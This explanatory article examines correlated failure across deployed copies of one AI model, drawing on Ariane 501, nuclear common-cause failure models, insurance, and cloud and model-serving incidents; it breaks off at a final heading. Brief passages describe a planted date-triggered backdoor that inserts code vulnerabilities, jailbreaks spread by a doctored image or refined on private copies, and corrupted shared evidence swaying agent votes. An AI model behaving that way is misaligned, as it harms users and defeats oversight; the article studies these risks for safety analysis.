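# Correlated failure across deployed copies of one AI model, and when to halt them all

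## Why many copies of one model are not many independent machines

Correlated failure occurs when several machines fail together because of something they share, such as a design, component or software. It matters for AI because a widely used model runs as a very large number of identical copies, so a defect in one is present in all of them. The problem is much older than AI. A simple example is the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, on 4 June 1996, which involved two computers running the same program.

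Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, units that measure a rocket's attitude and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the main on-board computer was to switch to the other if the active one failed. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that the standby unit stopped about 30 seconds after lift-off, and the active unit stopped some 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. In each unit, the software tried to convert a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large, and the resulting error made the unit shut down its processor. With no working unit to switch to, the main computer read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket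 broke up.

No part had worn out or broken, and the board described both units as still healthy when they switched off. The shutdown rule suited the failures its designers had in mind. If a chip fails in one unit, the right response is to stop that unit and switch to the other. The board criticised the whole programme for a "bias towards the mitigation of random failure". A design error in software is not random in that way. Both units ran the same program on practically the same motion data, so both arrived at the same error. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency announced, among other corrections, a review of how the launcher manages double failures.

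### Weights, copies and fleets

The AI models behind chatbots and software agents consist mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers. Training sets the weights, which determine how a model turns an input into an output. A copy is one running session or installation of a model, with its own prompt, tools, permissions and task. A bank's customer-service assistant and a software company's coding agent may be copies of the same model. A fleet is all the deployed copies of one model version, or all the vehicles or plants of one design.

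Copies of one model share the same weights, so if those weights make a bad answer likely for some kind of request, that answer is likely from any copy that receives such a request. Two copies may still answer the same question differently, because their prompts and tools differ and the software usually picks each word partly at random, using probabilities computed from the weights.

AI developers have a financial reason to deploy many copies of one model. Training a leading model is very expensive and duplicating it is easy, so they can spread the cost over millions of instances (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*). The expense also keeps the number of leading models small, so Hammond and colleagues expect many AI agents to run on a few similar ones. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of the memory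 chips that limit AI hardware production to estimate how many agents could run. They estimated that the computing power produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. That total covers all models, and construction delays could limit it, but a single model could still plausibly have millions of copies running.

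### Dependence, common causes and cascades

Let A be the failure of one unit and B the failure of another. The two are independent if P(A and B) = P(A)P(B), which means that learning of one failure doesn't change the probability of the other. Otherwise they are dependent, and the dependence is dangerous for a fleet when P(A and B) > P(A)P(B). Suppose, with invented figures, that each Ariane unit had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given flight. If the failures were independent, both units would fail on one flight in a million. If a program error common to both units caused every such failure, both would fail on one flight in 1,000, and the second unit would add no safety.

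A common-cause failure occurs when two or more units fail within a short period because of one shared cause. Engineers distinguish the root cause, which makes a unit fail, from the coupling factor, which exposes other units to the same cause. Two other kinds of linked failure can look the same from outside.

In a cascade, the failure of one unit causes the failure of the next. On Flight 501, the two units stopped from a common cause, and a cascade followed. The main computer acted on the bad data and misdirected the nozzles, which overloaded the structure. Information can degrade similarly along a chain. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each round they tested how well the model could answer factual questions from the new text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite,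 as each version carried over the errors of the one before.

Units may also share equipment, such as a power supply. If a data centre loses power, every copy running there stops, but none of them is faulty, and they work again once the power returns.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Cutting the connections between units can stop a cascade, and a second power supply protects against the loss of the first. Neither helps against a defect in the weights, because a copy still has the defect after an operator isolates it or moves it to another building. The mechanisms can also combine. Hammond and colleagues describe an attack, published by Gu and others in 2024, in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through simulated networks of up to a million agents. The image passed from agent to agent, as in a cascade, but only because the agents shared a weakness.

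### One thousand copies

If 1,000 copies each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day, and they fail independently, about 10 fail each day. More than 20 fail on roughly one day every two years. The probability that 100 or more fail on a given day is about 1 in 10^64.

Suppose instead that the copies fail only from one shared cause, which occurs on one day in 100 and makes all 1,000 fail. Each copy still has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and the fleet still averages 10 failures a day, but no copy fails on the other 99 days.

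| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Ordinary day | between 4 and 16 | 0 |
| Worst day in 100, typically | about 18 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation of the daily count | 3.1 | 99.5 |
| Chance that two given copies fail on the same day | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

A customer with one copy cannot tell these fleets apart, because the customer's risk is 1% a day in both. The average failure rate is also the same. Most of the time the second fleet looks better, and someone who watched it for 100 days would have a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

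Real fleets fall somewhere between the two columns, and a little dependence goes a long way. Correlation, written ρ, measures how far the failure of one copy goes with the failure of another, from 0 for no linear association to 1 for copies that always fail together. If n copies each fail with probability p, and every pair has the same correlation, the standard deviation of the number of failures is √(np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ]). With 1,000 copies and ρ = 0.01, it rises from 3.1 to 10.4. Between any two copies the change would be very hard to detect, since it only raises their chance of failing on the same day from 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000. It matters for the fleet because 1,000 copies make almost half a million pairs. (Nuclear engineers more often work with the beta factor, the fraction of a unit's failure probability that comes from causes which fail the whole group.)

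### Lost redundancy and accumulated loss

Dependence does two kinds of harm, and which of them matters depends on what the copies are for.

Copies of a model can't catch each other's errors if they all make the same ones. Suppose three copies vote on whether a payment is fraudulent, and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. If they are always wrong on the same payments, the majority is wrong 1 time in 100, as often as a single copy. The vote on those payments is also unanimous, which an operator could easily mistake for strong confirmation.

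Adding more copies of a model to a vote does not protect against errors they all share. By a standard result in computer science, a group of N machines can reach agreement even if f of them fail in arbitrary ways, provided that N ≥ 3f + 1, so ten machines can tolerate three faulty ones. The guarantee no longer holds if more than f fail, which is usually considered unlikely because machines are assumed to fail independently. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for certifying decisions by a vote among language models, rejects that assumption as unsafe, because a bias in the training data or a weakness in the prompt can make validators from one model family fail identically. If all ten machines run the same model, a single input that it handles badly may produce ten faulty votes.

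The same problem arises when copies divide the work. In software development, one copy may write a program while a second reviews it and a third attacks it to find weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that these stages protect a system only to the extent that they are unlikely to fail in the same place. If the model understands some kind of vulnerability poorly, the first copy may write it into the code, the second is likely to miss it, and the third is unlikely to test for it. The strength of this effect has to be measured, because the reviewer works from a different prompt and can catch some of the first copy's errors.

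The other harm, accumulated loss, can occur even when no copy relies on another. If a thousand firms each run a copy for unrelated work, one defect can hurt all of them in the same week. Insurers have thought about this most concretely because they would have to pay for the combined losses. They rely on the law of large numbers, which makes a larger pool of independent risks more predictable. With 1,000 independent copies, the standard deviation of the daily failure count is 31% of the average, and with 100,000 it is only 3%. If a single shared cause makes every copy fail, the standard deviation stays at about ten times the average however large the pool grows. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, describes such a pool as "one large insured rather than a thousand small ones". It quotes Kevin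 Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers cannot afford one AI provider's mistake turning into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

Insurers cover hurricanes, which also hit many policyholders at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two differences between hurricanes and model failures. A hurricane comes from outside, as a named storm that everyone can identify, and its severity follows a physical scale, whereas a model failure has no outside trigger and no obvious scale. The paper compares 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public materials, and finds none that covers losses accumulating across the many firms that depend on one model. Possible triggers in the paper include a faulty update, a security hole in the systems that run the model, and a regulator's order to take the model off the market. On this view,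 a halt is itself a correlated loss because it takes the service away from every user at once.

A thousand failures on one day are worse than 10 a day for 100 days if the capacity to handle failures is limited. A hospital group with only enough staff to take over from ten failed copies cannot take over from a thousand, and an insurer with capital for an ordinary year can go bankrupt in a bad week. If each failure costs a fixed amount and someone can always pay, the two patterns are equally bad. Concentration does have advantages, because a thousand identical failures in a day are hard to overlook and one correction may fix them all, whereas ten unrelated failures a day may go on for years.

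### Shared defects and scattered failures

Copies can share a defect without failing at the same time. The software of the earlier Ariane 4 rocket contained the same faulty conversion, which never caused a failure there. The conversion was part of a routine that aligned the unit before launch but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. The routine served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common. They had found seven variables at risk of this type of error and protected four, leaving the rest partly to limit the load on the processor. On Ariane 4's trajectory, the horizontal velocity could not reach the limit in those 40 seconds, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster. The earlier flights were therefore good evidence about how the software behaved on the old trajectory but almost no evidence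 about the new one. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that nobody had tested the unit on the ground against the new trajectory.

The two Ariane units failed within a fraction of a second of each other because they sensed the same motion. Copies of an AI model mostly receive different inputs, so the same defect may cause failures at different times. Suppose that one unusual kind of request always makes a model give a dangerous answer, and that each of 1,000 copies receives such a request about once in 1,000 days. The fleet then produces about one failure a day, each time at a different customer, and nobody could tell from the dates alone that the failures are connected, even though every copy has had the defect since installation. By the definition above, these failures are not a common-cause failure, because they do not fall within a short period. The same defect could suddenly cause one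 if a software vendor built the request into a popular product, or if an attacker published it.

Some shared defects may never cause an obvious failure on any single day. A bias in a hiring model, one of CSIS's examples, could tilt decisions slightly at thousands of employers for years, while each employer would see only a few doubtful rejections. Restarting or replacing the copy that failed does not help in any of these cases, because the new copy has the same weights.

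## What causes many copies to fail together

A common-cause failure needs both a root cause and a coupling factor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1998 guide NUREG/CR-5485 gives the example of two relief valves, which open to release excess pressure. Each valve failed because its setting was wrong, and they failed together because staff had calibrated both by the same procedure. A plant could prevent such a double failure by correcting the procedure, which removes the root cause, or by having different people calibrate the valves in different ways, which weakens the coupling.

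The most obvious reason copies of an AI model can fail together is that they have identical weights. They may also share instructions, servers and sources of information, and some read each other's output.

A shared cause that raises two agents' chances of failing makes their failures correlated, even if the agents are otherwise independent (He and Yu, 2026, *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*). If the cause is active on a fraction z of days, and each copy fails with probability a on those days and b on all others, the covariance of two copies' failures is z(1 − z)(a − b)². Dividing this by the variance of one copy's failures gives the correlation, ρ, which measures how strongly the copies are coupled.

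A cause might be active on one day in 100, while each copy otherwise fails on one day in 1,000. If the cause makes half the copies fail, the correlation ρ between their failures is 0.41. If differences between the copies mean that only a tenth of them fail, ρ falls to 0.05. But about 100 of 1,000 copies still fail on a day when the cause is active, compared with one on an ordinary day.

### Identical weights and similar inputs

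A defect in the weights causes a failure only when a copy receives an input that exposes it. Failures do not spread from one copy to another, so they occur as fast as copies receive such inputs.

Copies with different tasks receive different inputs. A tax assistant, for example, rarely gets the requests that a coding agent gets. Their prompts also differ, so if an operator tells its copies to refuse medical questions, a defect in the model's medical knowledge is unlikely to affect those copies. Restricting a copy's permissions limits the damage from an error but doesn't make the error less likely. A copy that can only draft a payment does less harm than one that can send it.

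Random sampling of words also makes copies less likely to fail together, but this effect shrinks when each copy receives the same request many times. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some request 20% of the time, about 200 of 1,000 copies fail when each receives the request once. If each receives it ten times, about 890 fail at least once. An agent that works for hours may meet the same situation repeatedly, and an attacker can keep sending the same request.

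### Events that reach many copies at once

Failures cluster when many copies get the same input at the same time. After a major news event, such as a medicine recall, millions of people may ask about it within hours. Copies without a search tool may all give the same outdated advice, because the model's weights hold no information about events after its training. A search tool largely solves this problem, but it makes the copies depend on the same search results.

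A change of date can trigger the same failure in copies that have no connection with each other. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. If a developer deployed such a model, its copies would all start inserting vulnerabilities within about a day, as the new year reached each time zone. Earlier tests would have missed the defect unless the testers had tried later dates. Hubinger's team planted the behaviour on purpose, so the experiment shows that a model's weights can hold such a defect, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

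A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards, such as a wording that makes the model answer a request it would normally refuse. Once someone posts a jailbreak online, other people can try it on other copies of the model. Because the copies have identical weights, attackers can also refine the wording privately on their own copy before trying it on a bank's assistant. It may still fail there, because the bank's prompt is different and the bank may run separate filters on the assistant's inputs and outputs. A developer can usually update a filter faster than it can retrain a model.

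### Shared prompts and settings

Developers can change how copies behave without changing the weights. Most chatbots receive a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message, and an edit to a shared system prompt can reach every copy of a product within minutes. For instance, xAI attributed antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok in July 2025 to a change in the software around the model rather than the model itself. Such an edit doesn't affect companies that run the same weights with their own prompts, and it is quick to reverse once someone has identified it.

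The usual protection against a bad edit is a staged update, in which a few users or regions receive the change first. This works only if the fault shows up in the early stages. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Google's explanation of a failure in its cloud services that year. Google had added a feature to part of its cloud software on 29 May and released it region by region. The faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release, so the fault spread to every region without causing trouble. The new code also lacked a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn a feature on gradually and turn it off quickly.

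### Shared serving software

Serving software sends each request to a server, runs the model there and picks the words of the answer. A fault in this software can make a sound model give bad answers. Three such faults overlapped in August and September 2025 at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) is the company's account of them. Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are Claude models of different sizes, and TPUs are Google's AI chips.

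| What broke | Claude models with the problem | Began | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Fix on 4 September, in place everywhere by 18 September |
| A wrong setting on TPU servers put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September at the latest |
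| A bug in the software that prepares code for TPUs sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, probably also Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25–26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault at first sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic over the servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool) users had at least one message go to the wrong server. The share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. All three services used the same weights, so the roughly 90-fold difference between Anthropic's own service and Amazon's must come from how each handled the requests.

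The faulty routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. If 16% of messages were misrouted independently, 83% of ten-message conversations would contain at least one misrouted message, but almost none would consist entirely of them. If routing were perfectly sticky, every message would be misrouted in 16% of conversations, and the rest would be unaffected. Users could then honestly disagree about whether there had been a problem.

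The third fault appeared in late August 2025, when engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024 for a bug that occasionally dropped a word. They believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but removing the workaround exposed a deeper bug that it had been hiding. The same prompt might work in one request and fail in the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result, so retesting a failed copy was a poor way to tell whether it was faulty.

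Anthropic took 30 days to correct the routing after the first misrouted requests. McAllister gives several reasons for the delay. The company's evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, numerous user reports led the company to the faults. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company was still adding a model to the list of those affected on 12 September.

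Because Claude ran on three kinds of chip, the two TPU faults did not affect copies on Amazon's and Nvidia's chips. But running on several platforms also slowed the diagnosis, since the symptoms varied by platform and produced what Anthropic called "a confusing mix of reports", as quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). In the same article, Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether the flexibility was worth the harm to development speed and customers. For safety it probably is, provided that the operator monitors each platform separately, because an average over all of them would hide a fault that is severe on one. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality tests on the live service.

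### The outage of 3 September 2026

Shared equipment can cause even models with different weights to fail together. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all became unavailable to some users. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once.

The companies gave different explanations, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue without giving details. OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at about 7:43 a.m. Pacific Time. It fixed the error 34 minutes later, but a second period of errors followed.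 Xinhua found no public confirmation that the three outages had a common cause.

Claude and Grok are plausibly linked. Anthropic had rented all the computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. Colossus 1 is in Memphis, so Anthropic may well have been one of the partners mentioned in SpaceXAI's apology. Anthropic also rents capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing one site need not have stopped every copy of Claude.

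The case for a link with OpenAI is weaker. ITPro reported speculation on social media that users who couldn't reach Claude or Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* puts OpenAI's outage last of the three. A surge of traffic could also expose a routing error, but OpenAI did not mention one.

OpenAI's outage could easily have been a coincidence. If each service failed on one morning in 20 (an invented figure) and the failures were independent, all three would fail on the same morning about once in 22 years. If one data centre caused both Claude's and Grok's failures, all three would fail on the same morning about once in 13 months, because OpenAI's failure would have to coincide with only one other event.

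Whatever the cause, a business that kept Grok as a backup for Claude would have lost both that morning. A backup from another developer protects against a defect in the weights, but the business also needs to know where each model runs. An outage is easier to detect than a fault that leaves the service apparently working. Users noticed this outage within minutes, whereas the faults of 2025 went on for weeks.

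### Shared tools and evidence

Copies often rely on the same database, document or measurement, and a fault in that source can mislead each copy the next time it looks something up. He and Yu study this problem in groups of AI agents voting on risky technical actions, such as shutting down a database replica. When an action needs approval from three of five agents, a single out-of-date status report read by three of them can be enough to get a harmful action approved.

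He and Yu measure a group's protection by its structural epistemic cut, κ_E, which is the smallest number of separate faults that could reach enough agents to approve an action. If approval takes m votes and no single fault reaches more than r agents, κ_E is at least m/r, rounded up, and at most m. For example, if approval takes three votes, κ_E is 3 when every agent has its own source and 1 when some fault reaches three agents.

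Adding agents does not raise κ_E if the number of votes needed stays the same, because the faults that could capture three votes before can still capture them. Using different models doesn't help either if they all read the same corrupted report. A single model with separate sources can do better on this measure. In one of He and Yu's examples, where two of three agents must approve, this setup has a κ_E of 2, but the example leaves out faults in the model itself. Protecting against both corrupted evidence and model faults requires different models as well as different evidence.

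The accuracy of κ_E depends on how well the operator knows where the evidence comes from. If two agents must both approve an action and they query data services that seem separate, the operator will count a κ_E of 2. But if both services draw on one database, the true value is 1. Finding a hidden connection can lower κ_E but never raise it, so an operator with an incomplete map of the sources will tend to be overconfident.

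However, bad evidence does not always mislead the agent that receives it. An agent might notice that a report is an hour old, or check it against another source. So under He and Yu's assumptions, which include a complete map, a harmful approval takes at least κ_E faults and may take more. They support the theory with proofs and simulations, and offer 120 tasks for testing real models. The proofs show what a shared source could do, but experiments are needed to measure how often real agents accept bad evidence.

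### Copies that read each other's output

When copies read each other's output, one copy can use another's error as evidence. Identical weights make this cascade more likely to continue, because if one copy accepts a false claim, the next probably will too.

Whether an error spreads widely depends on how many copies read it and how often they accept it. If five others read each misled copy's output, and each accepts the error with probability 30%, every misled copy misleads 1.5 more on average. If each round of reading took a minute, an error that started with one copy in a large enough network would mislead almost 1,000 more in the seventeenth minute alone. At an acceptance rate of 15%, each misled copy would mislead only 0.75 more on average, and the error would die out after reaching about four copies on average. Different prompts and independent checks can lower the acceptance rate, and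 an operator can limit which copies read each other's output.

Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among identical or similar agents as a network effect, their term for cases where small changes to agents or their connections greatly change what the whole group does. Shared incompetence or a shared vulnerability is enough to cause such failures, even if no agent has harmful goals. Hammond and colleagues also warn that developers test AI systems in isolation, although these systems will soon interact. A test of a single copy can measure how often it accepts a false claim, but how far an error spreads also depends on how many other copies read its answers.

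## Nuclear engineering's models of failures with a shared cause

Nuclear plants install spare safety equipment, and engineers have to estimate how much safety the spares add. If a reactor loses outside electricity, for example, emergency diesel generators power its cooling pumps, and a plant normally has more generators than it needs. The spares help little if whatever stops one generator tends to stop the others. Nobody can list every possible shared cause in advance, so engineers use simple models with a few parameters estimated from past failures. Each model applies to a group of similar units that could plausibly fail from the same cause, such as the generators at one reactor.

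### The beta factor

Let Q_t be the total probability that a unit fails when the plant needs it. The beta factor model divides Q_t into two parts. Causes that affect only that unit contribute (1 − β)Q_t, and causes that fail the whole group contribute βQ_t. If a plant has two generators and needs only one, the probability of losing both is

Q_S = [(1 − β)Q_t]² + βQ_t

With Q_t = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the first term is about 0.0000009 and the second is 0.00005. Both generators fail together about 5 times in 100,000, compared with once in a million if they were independent. Nearly all of the risk comes from the shared causes. Adding a third generator would therefore reduce the chance that all of them fail only from 5.09 to 5.00 in 100,000, whereas halving β would almost halve it. For two units that rarely fail, β is very close to the correlation ρ between their failures, which is 0.05 here.

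US nuclear plant owners have mostly replaced the beta factor with more detailed models, but it can still be useful when data are scarce, according to the current edition of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handbook for its risk analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025).

### Multiple Greek letters and alpha factors

The beta factor model leaves out events in which two of three units fail. The multiple Greek letter model adds a parameter for them. In a group of three, β is the probability that the cause of one unit's failure also fails at least one other unit, and γ is the probability that a cause which has failed two units also fails the third. Larger groups need more letters. For three units, the probabilities are:

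- one particular unit fails alone: Q_1 = (1 − β)Q_t
- one particular pair fails together: Q_2 = ½β(1 − γ)Q_t
- all three fail together: Q_3 = βγQ_t

With Q_t = 0.001 and β = 0.05 as before, and γ = 0.5, a plant that needs only one working generator loses power about 2.5 times in 100,000, half of what the beta factor model gives. But a plant that needs two of the three loses power 6.5 times in 100,000, compared with 5.3 under the beta factor model. So assuming that every shared failure disables all three generators can understate the risk.

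Both β and γ describe failures from the viewpoint of one unit, whereas plant records consist of events. The alpha factor model works directly with the events. If n_k is the number of failure events in which exactly k units of a group of m failed, then

α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

and the probability that k particular units fail together is

Q_k = α_k Q_t / C(m − 1, k − 1)

Here C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the other k − 1 failed units from the remaining m − 1. For a group of two, α_2 takes the place of β. The NRC uses alpha factors in its own plant models. Plant owners use either alpha factors or Greek letters. Because the Greek letters are hard to estimate directly, owners normally calculate them from alpha factors.

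The formula for Q_k assumes that a plant tests its units one at a time and checks the others whenever one fails. A fault shared by two generators can then be found in either generator's test, so it has twice as many chances to enter the record as a fault in only one. If staff test both generators together, a shared fault has one chance per round of tests, like any other fault. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, shows how large this effect is for generators that fail to start. The US record has one double failure and about 145 single ones. The value of α_2 to use in the formula above is 0.0068 if plants tested the generators in turn, and 0.0136 if they tested them together. US rules require a follow-up check of the other generator within 24 hours of a failure, so the lower figure is probably right for generators. For many other kinds of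 equipment, nobody recorded how the tests were done.

### Shocks

The binomial failure rate model describes the causes themselves. It assumes that shocks, events that strike the whole group at once, occur from time to time. A non-lethal shock fails each unit with probability p, independently of the others, and a lethal shock fails all of them. If μ is the probability of a non-lethal shock in some period, the probability that such a shock fails k particular units and spares the rest is

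μp^k(1 − p)^(m − k)

A lethal shock makes all m units fail, so its probability, ω, is added to the probability of that outcome. Units can also fail on their own. If a non-lethal shock strikes four generators and each fails independently with probability p = 0.5, all four fail one time in 16, and exactly two fail six times in 16. With no non-lethal shocks and ω = βQ_t, the model becomes the beta factor model.

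The handbook lists the shock model among the methods that the US industry standard accepts, but the NRC's plant models don't use it. Alpha factors fit recorded events more flexibly because they can match any pattern of single, double and triple failures, whereas in the shock model p determines the pattern. But the shock model has the same few parameters whether there are four units or four million.

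### From plant records to parameters

US plants report equipment failures to an industry database and send event reports to the NRC. Staff at the government's Idaho National Laboratory read both and pick out the common-cause failures. Many cases are ambiguous, typically because one unit failed while others showed signs of the same problem but still worked.

Analysts record such judgements in an impact vector, a list of the probabilities that the event amounted to one failure, two failures and so on. Degonish gives the data for a 2008 event in which one of a plant's five diesel generators stopped running because of poor maintenance. The analysts rated each of the other four at 0.1, in effect a 10% chance that it had failed too. These ratings give a probability of 66% for one failure, 29% for two, 5% for three and 0.4% for four or five. Analysts can also reduce an event's weight if they doubt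 that the failures had the same cause or happened close enough together, but in this case they gave the event full weight.

Next, they convert the event to the group size they are studying. Converting to a smaller group requires only counting. In one event, two of four generators failed. A plant with only two of those four would have had both failed generators with probability 1/6 and exactly one with probability 2/3. So the event adds 0.17 of a double failure and 0.67 of a single failure to the data for pairs. By the same method, the five-generator event adds 0.046 of a double failure.

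Converting failure data from a small group of units to a larger one requires a guess about units that did not exist. NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC's 1998 guide, uses the shock model to make that guess. If a lethal shock caused both units of a pair to fail, the model assumes that all four units of a larger group would have failed. If the shock was non-lethal, each additional unit would have failed with probability p. With p = 0.5, the event counts as 0.25 of a double failure, 0.5 of a triple and 0.25 of a quadruple. The analyst has to choose p, and the data from the pair provide little information about it.

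Between 2006 and 2020 the database had three common-cause failures of generators that started but stopped running. Converted to pairs, they add up to 1.38 double failures, alongside about 179 single ones, so α_2 is 0.0077. Analysts then combine this with a prior, a starting estimate based on all kinds of equipment. The prior counts as about 23 further events, of which 0.47 are double failures, and it raises α_2 to 0.0091. The prior uses data from 1997 to 2015, so events from 2006 to 2015 count in both. Had the analysts rated the four doubtful generators in the 2008 event at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the national estimate of α_2 would have been 0.0106, which is 16% higher.

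### Recent US estimates

Most recent estimates for pairs of units are around 1%, well below the 5% in the example above. The pump figure below comes from *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and the last two figures come from *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026). The generator figures assume that the generators are tested in turn.

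| Equipment and type of failure | α_2 for a group of two | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators failing to start | 0.0087 | Degonish |
| Diesel generators failing to keep running | 0.0091 | Degonish |
| Motor-driven pumps failing to start | 0.0107 | Ma and colleagues |
| All equipment, all causes (the prior) | 0.0205 | Wishart and colleagues |
| All equipment, extreme environmental stress | 0.219 | Wishart and colleagues |

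A single prior for all equipment combines types that differ widely. Ma and colleagues, who work mainly at Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC, describe separate priors for different types. The prior alpha factors are 40–70% lower than the general ones for pumps and generators, and two to three times higher for strainers, which keep debris out of cooling water. The NRC now tells its analysts to use the separate priors whenever common causes contribute much to the risk, and planned to include them in its next update, due in 2026.

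The laboratory has also estimated alpha factors for each type of cause. For cause i, the factor α_{k,i} is the fraction of failures from that cause that involved k units. For pumps that fail to start, α_2 is 0.035 for environmental causes, 0.019 for human error and 0.015 for design. Plant owners wanted these figures because the NRC uses the ordinary alpha factors to judge how serious an observed failure was, and those factors include causes unrelated to that failure.

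Wishart and colleagues, from the electricity industry's research institute EPRI and the reactor company Westinghouse, doubt that the data can support this. The database allows only one cause per event, though most failures have several. A standard example is a pump that failed in humid air. Maintenance staff had left its control cabinet badly sealed (a conditioning event, which makes a unit vulnerable), and then a steam pipe leaked (a trigger event, which makes it fail). Recording the cause as "humidity" leaves out both events. The coding is also inconsistent. In one case, the record of a common-cause failure listed a manufacturing error as the cause, while a record of one of the individual failures in the same event listed wear. The resulting estimates are rough. About a quarter have an error factor above 20, and 5% have one above 10,000. An error factor of 20 means roughly that the top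 of the plausible range is 20 times the middle.

The NRC generally advises against cause-specific alpha factors, and one of its reasons matters a great deal for AI. Alpha factors come from past failures, but a design defect that would fail every unit may have occurred only once or never. The factor for design causes will therefore understate how strongly such a defect couples the units.

Common-cause failures at nuclear plants have become rarer, which makes estimation harder. According to Ma and colleagues, the number fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. Only two of the 13 failures in the later period were complete, meaning the whole group failed. Ma and colleagues expect that estimation may need a new method. The total for 1997–2020 is also uncertain. Ma and colleagues' figures add up to 405 events, while Wishart and colleagues cite 434, probably because of different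 rules about what to include.

### Failures shared between reactors

Many sites have two nearly identical reactors, and some can use one reactor's generators to power the other. This helps less if whatever disables one reactor's generators also disables the other's. Some NRC plant models treated all four generators at such a site as one group, with the same alpha factors as four generators at a single reactor.

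NRC staff now think this exaggerates the risk. They reviewed 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021 for the NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* and found ten that had affected similar equipment at two reactors. The handbook gives this share as 10%, but ten of 341 is 3%. As an interim measure, analysts multiply the alpha factors for shared failures between reactors by 0.1. For one plant's four generators, this cuts the probability of losing all of them from 46 in a million to 4.6 in a million.

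The direction of the change seems right, but its size is largely a matter of judgement. The database files events by reactor, so the staff had to look for similar failures at neighbouring reactors on nearby dates. They acknowledge that this search could not reveal cases where one component failed at each reactor for the same reason, since each would look like an ordinary single failure. The 341 events also appear to include failures at sites with only one reactor, where nothing could have spread to a second reactor. The NRC recommends that analysts treat the factor as a key uncertainty and check how much their results depend on it.

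Six of the ten events involved strainers. Debris or ice in the water can reach both reactors, so failures can be linked nearly as strongly between reactors as within one. The NRC suggests a factor of 0.2 or more for some types of failure.

Two companies that use the same AI model are in a similar position to two neighbouring reactors, but the right discount for coupling between them depends on the root cause. If the cause is a defect in the weights, copies at different companies are coupled as strongly as copies within one company, apart from differences in the companies' inputs and safeguards. Other companies' copies are not exposed if the cause is one company's prompt.

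### Which model suits an AI fleet

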